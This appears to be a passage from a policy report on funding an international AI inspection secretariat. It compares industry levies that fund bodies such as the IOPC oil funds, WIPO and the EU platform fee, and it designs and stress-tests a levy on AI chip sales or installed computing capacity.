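An endowment is the only one of these remedies that removes the yearly funding decision. The secretariat would invest a large sum and fund itself from the returns. If it could safely spend 4% a year, a $300 million budget would require a $7.5 billion endowment, which governments are very unlikely to give at once. A partial endowment is more realistic. The 50 elite model testers in the earlier payroll estimate would cost $50 million a year at $1 million each, and $1.25 billion would pay for them permanently. These testers would be the hardest staff to defend in a yearly budget debate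 and the hardest to replace after a cut.

An endowment suits a small core of experts better than a growing force of inspectors, because investment returns would not rise with the number of data centres. Its owners would also need to spread it across several countries and currencies, because a single host government that could freeze the account would have more power over the secretariat than any member that paid its dues late.

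## Industry levies that already fund international bodies

Governments are unlikely to give billions for an endowment, but several international bodies are already funded partly or wholly by yearly payments from companies. Some of these levies fix in advance the total *B* that the body needs and divide it by the industry's activity *Q*, so the rate is *B*/*Q*. If activity halves, the rate doubles and the body's income stays the same. Others fix the rate, so the body's income halves when activity does.

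### Companies that receive oil by sea

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay people who suffer damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's cover is not enough. In over 45 years, they have dealt with more than 150 incidents, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 122 member states, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

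Any company or authority that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year must contribute to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds, 2025).

1. Each member state tells the Fund's director which companies received that much oil, and how much.
2. An assembly of the member governments decides how much money the Fund needs.
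3. The director divides that sum by all the oil that contributors received, which gives a rate per tonne.
4. The director sends each company an invoice, and the company pays the Fund directly.

For 2025 the assembly set a general levy of £8 million on about 1,445 million tonnes of oil, or 0.55 pence a tonne. Levies for three spills brought the total to £34.5 million. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £236,000 in total, or 2.4 pence a tonne. At $70 a barrel, a tonne of crude costs about $500, so the levies add less than 0.01% to its price.

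A member state owes the Fund nothing unless it has volunteered to pay on its companies' behalf, so a finance ministry can't hold back the Fund's income the way the United States held back the OPCW's. But if a government fails to report who received oil, the Fund has nobody to invoice. The members have authorised the director to send invoices based on estimates, even for past years, according to Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*. When a state's reports are two years late, the Fund also delays compensation to that state's public authorities. Companies that pay late owe interest, though the Fund waived it for Iran when sanctions blocked payment (Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*).

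The amount companies owe the 1992 Fund depends on recent spills. They owed nothing in March 2021 and £63 million in March 2025. An inspectorate with a monthly payroll would struggle with income this uneven, but the Fund can manage because its administration costs only £5.9 million a year. IOPC Funds also raised its working capital to £19 million for 2026, more than three years of administrative spending, although part of it is there to pay claims.

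After settling every claim from a large spill, the Fund returns any leftover money to the companies that contributed, in proportion to their payments. Companies paid £78 million after the tanker *Nakhodka* broke up off Japan in 1997 and got back £38.3 million. Under the UN's old rule, by contrast, even members in arrears received credits.

The Supplementary Fund, which pays for the worst oil spills in some member states, at first capped the share paid by any one country's companies at 20% of total contributions, which raised the rate for companies elsewhere. Japan's companies received 31.64% of the oil in 2006. They paid about 0.11 pence a tonne, while companies elsewhere paid about 0.20 pence, or 85% more. Under the treaty, the cap lapsed once the total oil received passed a billion tonnes, so the concession to one large payer was temporary.

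The annual report of the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds describes them as "Funded by oil industry, managed by governments", and the companies have no vote. The United States has never joined, and China applies the Fund convention only to Hong Kong. The Funds can operate without two of the largest oil importers because they only compensate victims in member states. An AI secretariat could also collect a levy without the United States and China, but it would have little to inspect.

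### Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates laboratories around the world that collect influenza viruses and share them with manufacturers. Since 2011, its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework has asked the vaccine, drug and diagnostics companies that use this network to help fund it. Together they are due to pay $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. WHO's members set the figure at about half of the network's running costs. It has stayed the same while US prices have risen by about 40%, so it now buys roughly 30% less.

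WHO collects the money itself. Every year it sends a questionnaire to existing payers, to companies and institutions that do influenza research, and to everyone who has received virus material through the framework. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, an article that argues the manufacturers' case, a company's share depends mainly on its sales of seasonal flu vaccine, and most manufacturers pay although they aren't obliged to.

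The companies have a good payment record. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total collected at $350 million. Fifteen full payments would have come to $420 million, so the companies have paid at least 83% of what WHO could have asked for.

Manufacturers probably pay because they need the viruses. To get a sample of a potential pandemic strain, a manufacturer must sign a binding agreement with WHO, as *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains. Vaccine makers typically promise at least 10% of their output in a pandemic, either donated or sold at an affordable price. The agreement covers doses rather than cash, but it gives companies good reason to stay on friendly terms with WHO.

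The money pays for pandemic preparation and response and for the framework's secretariat. WHO and an advisory group write six-year spending plans, and independent experts review the projects. Manufacturers may comment on the drafts, but *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that they feel ignored and find it hard to see what the money has achieved. This is some evidence that paying has not given them control. However, the comparison with AI is limited because WHO doesn't fail manufacturers' products in a test, and an AI company that was free to stop paying its inspectors might do so as soon as it received a bad result.

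### A share of carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund helps developing countries cope with climate change, and its founders meant it to have an income that didn't depend on donors. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of emissions they cut, and could sell the credits to companies and governments in richer countries. The UN registry put 2% of each batch of new credits into the Fund's account before the developer received the rest, and the World Bank sold the Fund's share. Only projects in the least developed countries were exempt.

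Developers could not withhold the 2% because they never held it, which made this the most secure collection method of any levy here. But the Fund's income collapsed because its share was fixed at 2% while the price of a credit fell from over €20 in 2008 to under €1 by the end of 2012, after demand from European companies dried up. The value of the Fund's share fell from about 40 cents per credit to less than 2 cents. In total, the levy has raised only about $200 million.

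The Fund then turned to donors, though it was meant to operate without them. Governments pledged about $135 million in November 2025, against a target of $300 million. Its board, on which developing countries hold a majority, still controls the spending but not the Fund's income. The Paris Agreement's new carbon market raises the Fund's share to 5%, but that market has been slow to start and prices could fall again.

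### Air tickets, patents and satellites

France has charged air passengers a solidarity levy since 2006, mainly to support global health. Airlines add the charge to tickets and pay it to the French tax authorities. Unitaid, a WHO-hosted agency that develops and promotes affordable treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, was one of the first recipients and got about €85 million a year from France in the early 2020s. A few other countries have adopted similar levies.

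Unitaid's income from France was never much safer than a voluntary contribution. French tax law applies to airlines that don't pay the ticket charge, but Unitaid has no remedy if France doesn't pay. In 2025 France raised the charge on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40 and used the extra money for its own budget. It also replaced the direct earmark for development with an ordinary budget line that parliament votes on each year.

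The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the most financially independent of these bodies. Its income is roughly 500 million Swiss francs a year, and over 90% of it comes from fees. Most of the fees come from applicants who use its system to seek patents in many countries at once. The basic filing fee is 1,330 francs, and applicants who don't pay lose their application. The United States owes about 1.1 million francs a year in dues, or 0.2% of WIPO's income, so a total American default would hardly affect its finances. WIPO's member governments still approve its budget.

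The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has more modest fee income. According to Curl, cost recovery, which includes publication sales and filing fees, provided 20.9% of its 2024 budget. Satellite operators need the ITU to register their planned use of radio frequencies, and it can cancel a filing if the fee isn't paid. Income from filings rises with the work they create, which an AI inspectorate with a growing number of sites would also want. Curl notes that governments can lose technical assistance if they don't pay their dues.

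### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to limit the risks their services create. The European Commission supervises them and charges them for the cost. This fee is the closest existing case to a levy on AI companies, because it pays for people who check a digital industry.

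The Commission estimates its yearly supervision costs and divides them between the platforms according to their number of users. The total was €45.2 million for 2023 and €58.2 million for 2024. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company with a net income of €50 billion owes at most €25 million. A company that makes a loss owes nothing, and profitable companies cover its share. An AI levy with the same cap could exempt a frontier developer that spent all its revenue on chips and salaries.

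Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block, rather than in the individual decisions. The court did not object to the fee itself, and it let the existing fees stand for up to 12 months after the judgments became final to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

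The companies therefore won but received no immediate refund, and the Commission kept its income. An AI treaty could avoid the same dispute by defining how to count whatever it charges for, either in its text or in an annex that members can amend. It would also need a court or tribunal to hear such complaints, because the secretariat would otherwise rule on complaints about its own charges.

### The shipping charge

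The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has spent two years trying to adopt a much larger levy. In April 2025 its members approved a draft by 63 votes to 16. Ships of more than 5,000 gross tons would have to use fuels with steadily lower emissions. According to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *UN negotiators signs off on $100/tCO2e marine carbon levy*, they would pay $100 for each tonne of greenhouse gas above a target. The same article puts the target at 17% below the 2008 level in 2028, falling to 43% below it in 2035.

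Revenue from the proposed global fee on shipping emissions would go into an IMO fund to invest in cleaner fuels, reward low-emission ships and help developing countries, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026). *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) put the expected income at up to $15 billion a year from 2030. That is 30 times the top of Curl's range for a body that enforces AI standards.

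The October 2025 adoption meeting voted to delay its decision by a year, although most observers had expected it to be a formality and 63 states had voted for the draft six months earlier. Before the meeting, the United States threatened tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge. Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* reported that President Trump called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and attacked the "bureaucracy" that would spend the money. Singapore proposed the delay, Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it, and the motion passed by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions.

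Schuler's sources said that the United States and Saudi Arabia also wanted the charge to need explicit acceptance by governments, which would have made it harder to enforce. Under the usual procedure, silence counts as consent. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can still overturn a vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The opponents included Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers.

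A year later the charge was no closer to adoption. In May 2026 members kept the draft as a basis for talks but allowed new alternatives. Five more days of talks in late November failed, and the IMO dropped the planned vote from its timetable, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The meeting ended on 4 December after countries put off the decision until 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so no ship could owe anything before about the middle of 2028. Saudi Arabia has proposed that shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions, which would leave the IMO with little or no money to manage.

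The shipowners were not the main obstacle. Their largest association, the International Chamber of Shipping, said after the vote that it was disappointed and that the industry needed clarity. A government might likewise block an AI levy that companies had said they would accept. But the shipping charge would deliberately raise fuel costs and move billions of dollars between countries, whereas a charge on chips or data centres that paid only for inspections could be far smaller. The American objection to an international bureaucracy with its own income would apply to both.

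### Who collects and who controls

| Levy or fee | Who collects | Recent income | What follows non-payment | Who controls spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution (1992 Fund) | The Fund, from companies | £34.5 million levied for 2025 | Interest | Member governments |
| Pandemic influenza | WHO, from manufacturers | $28 million a year due | No fixed penalty | WHO, with expert advisers |
| Carbon credits (Kyoto) | UN registry, before issue | Very little now; about $200 million in all | Cannot happen | Board with a developing-country majority |
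| French air tickets | French tax authorities | About €85 million a year to Unitaid in the early 2020s | Tax penalties for airlines, none for France | France sets the sum, Unitaid's board spends it |
| WIPO fees | WIPO, often through patent offices | Roughly 500 million francs a year | Applicant loses the application | Member governments |
| ITU fees | ITU | Part of the 20.9% of its 2024 budget from cost recovery | ITU can cancel the filing | Member governments |
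| EU platform fee | European Commission | €58.2 million for 2024 | Interest and recovery of the debt | European Commission |
| Shipping charge | IMO fund, if adopted | None; up to $15 billion a year expected | Not in force | IMO fund, if adopted |

Income is steadiest when a charge raises a fixed total or covers a service with constant demand. The Adaptation Fund's charge did neither. Without an inflation rule, a fixed total loses real value, as the influenza contribution has.

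An international body's independence from states depends mostly on who bills the payers. The oil fund and WIPO deal with payers directly or nearly so, and no single treasury can cut off their funding. But governments approve both budgets, so a majority could still impose a freeze like the OPCW's. They have less reason to do this when companies pay. Member states' dues to WIPO have stayed at around 17 to 18 million francs a year for about two decades, while its fee income has grown enormously.

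Independence from payers is harder to judge, because only the European Commission among these bodies regularly makes findings against the companies that fund it. Compulsory payment and a large number of payers both help protect independence. Curl's 45 or so AI companies are far fewer than the world's patent applicants, and a few of them would probably owe most of the money.

There is little sign that governments openly cut their contributions once a levy began raising money. WIPO's members let inflation reduce the value of theirs, and the ITU's basic unit of contribution has also stayed the same in Swiss francs for well over a decade. French aid is harder to interpret because the government counted the ticket levy revenue as part of its aid total and might otherwise have spent more from general taxes. In contrast, governments gave more to the Adaptation Fund as its levy failed. No comparison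 shows what any of these governments would have paid without the levy, so the evidence is weak both for and against displacement.

Most of these funds pay compensation or aid, which limits how far their record applies to inspection. Spill victims and countries that receive aid will defend a levy that benefits them, but an inspectorate has few such beneficiaries. Patent applicants and vaccine makers get something they want for their money, whereas companies do not want to be inspected. A compensation fund can also delay payments until the next levy arrives, but if an inspectorate misses a visit for lack of money, it may never recover the evidence.

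Only one of the international cases, the share taken from Iraq's oil revenue, paid for arms inspections, and the UN already held that money under sanctions. National regulators are a closer model for funding inspections through industry fees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, and it can suspend the licence of a plant that doesn't pay. An AI secretariat would have no such power over a data centre unless the treaty obliged the host government to act on its request.

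## Designing a levy on computing power

In 2026, legislators, economists and AI companies proposed dozens of ways to tax AI, but hardly any of the proposals would fund checks on what AI developers do. A secretariat could still borrow their ideas about what to charge. It needs little money compared with current spending on AI chips and data centres, so the rate matters less than who collects the money and which government can stop it.

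### What people have proposed

The proposal closest to a levy for oversight is in Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, would copy the EU's carbon market.

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of a model's ability.
2. It caps the total compute for such runs in a given period and auctions permits, which developers can then trade.
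3. Independent evaluators rate each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weaker ones needs more permits for the same amount of compute.
4. Random audits and rising penalties make cheating more expensive than compliance.

Christoph writes that the auction revenue can pay for audits, evaluation facilities and similar public goods in countries that lack them, but he fixes no share for any of them. Under his rating system, a secretariat that both rated developers and was funded by the auctions would earn more by judging developers harshly. If evaluators raised a developer's permit requirement by 50%, that developer would bid for more permits and push up the auction price. The secretariat's income would also be unsteady, as happened with EU carbon permits, whose price crashed after the EU issued too many at first.

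One option in the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) is for a consortium of large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions to a Global Fund for AI. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire skills, computing power, data and models. Other options are contributions from digital-asset exchanges, bonds backed by donors' pledges, and debt relief for countries that invest in AI. All the money would go to capacity-building, not oversight.

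Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an analysis of six American technology giants that earned $11 trillion between 2015 and 2024, or about $1.1 trillion a year. If they had donated 0.01% to 0.05% of their earnings each year, the fund would have received $110 million to $550 million a year. This is close to Curl's range for a body that enforces standards. However, any company could stop donating at any time, and donors would sit on the fund's steering committee.

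An older proposal, from about 2023, would tax the data used in training. The tax would equal *P* × *D* × *γ* minus an exempt amount, where *P* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the size of the training data in bytes, and *γ* is a constant that depends on the type of data. If *γ* were set so that the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text was $1 billion, the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents. Critics replied that taxing later companies does little for safety, because most of the danger comes from the first company to reach a new level of ability. They also thought developers could avoid the tax by training in a permissive country or building a large model from separately trained parts. Supporters wanted to spend the proceeds on a basic income, safety research or poorer countries. The tax would also be a weak source of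 income for inspectors, because only the developer knows how much data it used.

Taxes on tokens (word fragments) attracted more attention in 2026. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens sold to final consumers, set as a percentage of the price. Cloud companies would check the count, and the money would go to the customer's country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a token tax, as has Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, who wanted the revenue to go to a sovereign wealth fund (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026)). These plans are meant to replace lost taxes on wages or share out AI's gains.

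Most proposals in the US Congress concern data centres. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the centres' gross revenue at a rate still to be decided, and Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested 10%. A House bill would tax foundation models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), and Thomson Reuters reported that its sponsors want to use the proceeds to help workers who lose out to AI. Wyden's draft has better prospects than most because he will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027.

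Others have proposed different uses for revenue from taxing AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan to auction permits for compute and robots and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, wants a charge on every AI provider's revenue in Europe to support culture (ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*). *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes a British levy on large training runs and heavy use of models, with the proceeds held in trust for copyright owners. None of these proposals sets aside a fixed share for verification, and *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options only for American governments. An international levy would therefore have to compete with workers, artists and host communities, who all have more voters behind them than inspectors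 do.

### Six things a levy could charge

A levy to fund inspections should be charged on something that collectors can measure cheaply, that few people have to report, and that payers find hard to hide. It should also be tolerable to countries with very different AI industries.

| What the levy charges | Measurement | Who reports | Ways to avoid it | Countries that pay most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
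| Chip sales | Invoices and serial numbers | A handful of chip companies | Making chips in-house, buying from non-members | Those buying chips now |
| Installed capacity | Good once a chip register exists | Hundreds of large sites, or thousands with a low threshold | Hiding chips | Those hosting the most chips |
| Computing hours | Good in commercial clouds, poor elsewhere | Cloud companies and everyone with their own machines | Relabelling or splitting jobs | Those hosting the busiest chips |
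| Data-centre power | Electricity meters | Thousands of sites | On-site generators | Those with older chips or hot climates |
| Capital spending | Company accounts | A few dozen large companies | Leasing, or reclassifying spending | Those building fastest |
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Dozens of AI companies | Bundling AI with other products | Depends on where companies must report sales |

Installed capacity is a good basis for the levy, because the secretariat would need a chip register anyway and its workload rises with the number of sites. A yearly charge per chip gives owners only a very weak reason to leave chips off the register, since the saving would be tiny compared with the risk of being caught breaking a treaty. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 for an H100. A 0.14% charge on sales would be about $43 per chip. If the installed stock equals three years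 of sales, a yearly charge on installed chips would raise the same revenue at roughly $15 per chip.

Charging for computing hours is harder. Christoph points out that cloud companies already track usage to the GPU-hour, but a company or an army with its own data centre doesn't bill anyone for usage. Irwin and colleagues add that an efficiency gain could halve the operations needed for the same output, and so halve a charge based on operations. This matters less to an inspectorate, which only has to cover its costs, than to a finance ministry trying to tax AI's economic value.

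A levy on tokens would work less well than one on hours of computing. The same sentence contains different numbers of tokens in different languages and models, so Irwin and colleagues suggest separate rates for each. The cheaper methods they propose for checking the count, which need no access to the model's inner workings, are still unsolved research problems. For now, auditors would have to examine how the model generates its output, and companies would resist that almost as much as a treaty inspection. Token prices also fall quickly, so a fixed charge per token would soon become either enormous or worthless, as The AI Daily Brief noted. Charging a percentage of the price would solve this last problem but not the others.

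Electricity use is the easiest basis for a levy to measure on site, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that some American progressives favour an excise on data centres' energy use. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. A levy of 0.12 cents per kilowatt-hour on that amount would raise $500 million. But much of the electricity powers computing for banks, shops and video services, which a treaty on AI has no reason to charge. Owners of old, inefficient chips would also pay more for the same computing than owners of new ones.

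Capital spending, revenue and profit are already audited, but each would be a poor base for the levy. Capital spending includes warehouses and offices as well as AI chips, and a company that rents its data centres reports little of it. Revenue misses internal research, military use and models that companies give away. Profit would be worse still. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so the companies that most need inspecting would pay nothing. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* does propose a coordinated global tax on profit, but its aim is to protect governments' revenue.

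### Why chip sales are easiest to collect

One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to United Nations (2025). A few other companies, led by Nvidia, design and sell them. The serial-number reports that a chip register needs could also serve as tax returns. The levy would apply once, before the chip entered a data centre. It would also cover smuggled chips, because the smuggler's supplier would already have paid it.

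A levy on chip sales favours anyone who bought early. A company with a million chips in place on the starting date would pay nothing on them, while a country building its first large data centre would pay on every chip. Big cloud companies could pass the charge on to customers, including those in poor countries that rent all their computing. Some companies, such as Google, design chips for their own use. These chips have no market price, so a treaty would have to base the charge on their computing capacity.

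The small number of collection points also makes the levy easy to stop. If Nvidia collected most of the money, one order from the US government could halt the payments. Collecting from TSMC would cover more chip designers but would be worse politically, because China claims Taiwan and would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that depended on Taiwanese authorities for its income. Chinese companies also design and make their own AI chips, and only the Chinese government could make them pay.

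### Washington's cut of chip sales to China

The nearest precedent for a charge at the point of sale comes from the United States, where the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD accepted export licences for China in August 2025 that gave the government 15% of the revenue. Oxford Economics, a consulting firm, described the arrangement as effectively an export tax and doubted that it would raise much (Onat, 2026, *U.S. Will Benefit Little from Chip Export Tax, Economic Advisory Firm Says*).

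The 15% share had a weak legal basis because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a problem that the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, also raised. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips, after a Commerce Department investigation found that such imports threatened national security. Factories abroad make about 90% of these chips, so chips bound for China can incur the tariff when they pass through the United States. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that the tariff serves the same purpose as the 15% share. The tariff has a firmer legal basis, since American law lets a president tax imports on national security grounds.

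The Tax Policy Center cites a Wall Street research firm's forecast that the 15% share would bring in about $2 billion, but the Center expected the companies and their buyers to find ways around the charge. The precedent is therefore better evidence that chip companies will agree to pay at the point of sale than of how much a government can collect. The companies agreed because they needed the licence, and an AI treaty could create similar leverage by making payment of the levy a condition of registering a chip and forbidding members' data centres to install unregistered chips.

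The U.S. Constitution's ban on export taxes would probably not stop an international levy on chips shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer outside the United States, since the ban covers goods exported from an American state. It might block a levy on chips made in Arizona and sold abroad.

### What the levy would raise

Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, equivalent to about $356 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The table shows the levy rate that would raise each budget from either Nvidia's sales or the four companies' investment. The two middle rows show the range that the IAEA's costs imply for a treaty covering 500 large data centres, and the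 outer rows show the ends of Curl's range.

| Yearly budget | Share of Nvidia's data-centre sales | Share of four companies' investment |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.014% | 0.007% |
| $175 million | 0.05% | 0.024% |
| $350 million | 0.10% | 0.048% |
| $500 million | 0.14% | 0.07% |

A flat 0.1% levy on Nvidia's sales would raise $356 million. Funding even the largest budget in the table would cost buyers $1.40 for every $1,000 they spend on chips, less than an ordinary movement in exchange rates.

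Members should fix the total raised each year, as the oil pollution fund's members do, rather than the rate. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in a year, so a levy of 0.14% that raised $500 million one year might raise $1 billion the next and $250 million after a crash.

Economists object more strongly to taxes on computing than to taxes on most things. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing in Brookings' *The future of tax policy* (2026), prefer taxing services that people consume to taxing equipment that companies use to produce other things. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly argues that a tax on chips or electricity accumulates as one company's product becomes the next company's input. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares such a tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) adds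 that investment would move abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, which already attract data centres.

These are good reasons to avoid a 10% tax, but they are much weaker against a 0.14% levy, because the harm from a small tax in a competitive market grows with the square of the rate. The standard estimate of lost value is ½ × *ε* × *t*² × *S*, where *S* is sales, *t* is the tax rate and *ε* is the percentage fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price. If *ε* is 1 and sales are $356 billion, a 0.14% levy would lose about $350,000 a year, and a 10% tax would lose about $1.8 billion. Nvidia's market isn't competitive, so each lost sale would cost more than the formula assumes. But while buyers want more chips than factories can make, such a small levy would probably not reduce sales. A levy that covered every member's chips would also give buyers less reason to move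 abroad than a national tax, because the buyer in Brazil would pay the same.

### A halt on training runs

If a treaty stopped all large training runs, Christoph's permits and the data tax would raise nothing just when the secretariat's work mattered most. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue more generally that a tax shrinks its own base if it slows AI, and probably does little to slow AI if it raises a lot of money. They add that a charge on training compute raises less as training becomes more efficient.

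A secretariat can avoid the dilemma by using the levy only to raise income and relying on the treaty's limits to slow AI development. The levy then needs a base that would survive a halt on training. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that most compute already goes to running models for users, which such a halt would still allow. If training accounted for 40% of chip sales and those sales stopped, the rate needed to raise $500 million would rise from 0.14% to 0.23%.

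The fall in sales could be much steeper for a while, because companies would use their idle training chips to serve users. If training had occupied 40% of all chips and demand for running models grew by 50% a year, the freed chips would cover that growth for about 15 months, during which companies would buy little except replacements. If sales fell by 90%, the levy would have to rise to 1.4%, which is still affordable but would fall on the few companies still buying.

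A levy on installed capacity doesn't have this weakness, since chips stay on the register whether they train models or answer questions. It makes sense to charge chip sales at first, when no register exists, and switch to a yearly charge on registered chips once inspectors have checked the first declarations. Moving small clusters into secure sites, as Scher and colleagues propose, would reduce the number of bills.

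### Who might misuse the levy

A secretariat funded by a percentage levy on all computing has a financial interest in more computing. Its director-general might hesitate to recommend a lower training limit or a slower expansion of data centres if either would mean dismissing staff. Setting the total budget in advance removes most of this conflict of interest. Some would remain, since under a budget formula tied to the number of sites the inspectorate would still grow with the industry. But the extra money would come with extra visits, and the secretariat would have no power to license new sites.

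Companies might seek influence in return for their money. If four companies paid $500 million between them, each would pay $125 million on average, and a company that could withhold that much would have power over the people testing its models. If chip sellers collected the levy, most AI developers would not pay it directly and could stop paying only by not buying chips. Google would be an exception because it makes chips for itself. Unlike the Secretary-General's fund, the treaty should also keep companies off the bodies that set the budget, and it should put all levy income into one general account so that no payer could choose how its money was spent.

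As the levy's main collector, Nvidia could have interests that conflict with the secretariat's. For example, the secretariat might want the company to redesign its chips to include new security functions. A legal duty to collect the levy, with the same penalties as for unpaid customs duties, would protect the secretariat better than an agreement with Nvidia.

Governments are the harder problem, because they guard the right to tax their own companies. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services that fell mainly on American firms, the United States threatened tariffs, and Irwin and colleagues accept that AI powers could block a token tax in the same way. On 20 November 2026 Trump said US companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and had not told his officials, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous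 tax' for US firms building data centers* (2026), so the tax may never be introduced. But the threat suggests that Washington sees American data centres abroad as part of its own tax base.

Other countries have the opposite complaint. The six technology giants in the Human Rights Watch analysis earned nearly half their revenue overseas but booked only about 30% of their taxes there. Many governments would welcome a charge based on where the customer or the chip is. They could start without the United States by collecting the levy on imported chips at their own borders. If members bought 20% of Nvidia's output, a 0.14% levy would raise about $100 million, enough for a modest secretariat but not for one covering 500 large data centres. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition with the EU's market size would be harder to intimidate than a single country, but the delayed shipping charge shows that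 tariff threats can also work against a large group.

A gentler option is to base each country's dues on its share of registered chips, so that the treaty itself taxes no companies. The World Trade Organization similarly bases its members' dues on their share of international trade, as Curl notes. Each government could decide whether to recover the money from its companies. The United States might soon have a source for its dues. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that a Senate bill ending one tax break for AI data centres would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. An American share of 22% in a $500 million annual budget would take less than 4% of that revenue. Congress would still have to approve the payment every year, which has caused problems for treaty bodies before.

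### Testing a mixed design

A mixed design would combine assessed dues, a levy and a reserve. Suppose a secretariat spends $300 million a year, with $120 million from dues and $180 million from a levy, and holds a $150 million reserve. Assume for illustration that American companies sell all the chips, and that the United States hosts 60% of them and owes 22% of the dues. The table compares how long the reserve would last if spending stayed the same.

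| Design | United States withholds its dues | It also blocks the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Dues only, no levy | $66 million lost a year, 27 months | No levy to block |
| Levy collected from chip sellers | $26 million lost, 68 months | $206 million lost, 9 months |
| Levy collected where chips are installed | $26 million lost, 68 months | $134 million lost, 13 months |
| Same, with no country's chips charged more than 22% of the levy | $26 million lost, 68 months | $66 million lost, 27 months |

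A levy helps a lot when a government stops paying its dues, as happened at the OPCW. But it makes a deliberate attack on the secretariat's funding more damaging, because one country's share of the AI industry is larger than the share of dues the UN's scale allows any country to owe. A levy on chip sales is the easiest kind to collect, but it is also the easiest to shut down.

A cap on each country's share would fix this but make rates unequal. On these assumptions, American owners would pay about $185,000 for every $1 billion of chips, and owners elsewhere about $990,000, more than five times as much. Companies outside the United States could fairly complain, although the higher figure is still below 0.1% of what the chips cost. The Supplementary Fund for oil spills had a similar but temporary imbalance in favour of Japan's companies. An AI treaty would need to keep its cap for as long as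 one country hosted most of the chips.

A government is also less likely to block a levy than to leave its dues unpaid. It can withhold dues by doing nothing, but to stop a levy that the secretariat bills directly to companies, it must order them not to pay. A government that did this would probably also have stopped admitting inspectors, so the secretariat would have lost much of its work in that country along with the money.

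The levy could fill the reserve faster than dues can. An extra 0.04% on one year of Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise $150 million, or half a year's budget, while a 5% surcharge on dues would take about a decade to raise as much. But the levy can't pay for the secretariat's first years, because members would first have to pass laws, agree on how to count chips and set up an appeals process for companies. Dues and deposits from governments would have to cover those years, and the treaty should set a minimum for dues so that finance ministries don't cut them as soon as the levy starts raising money.

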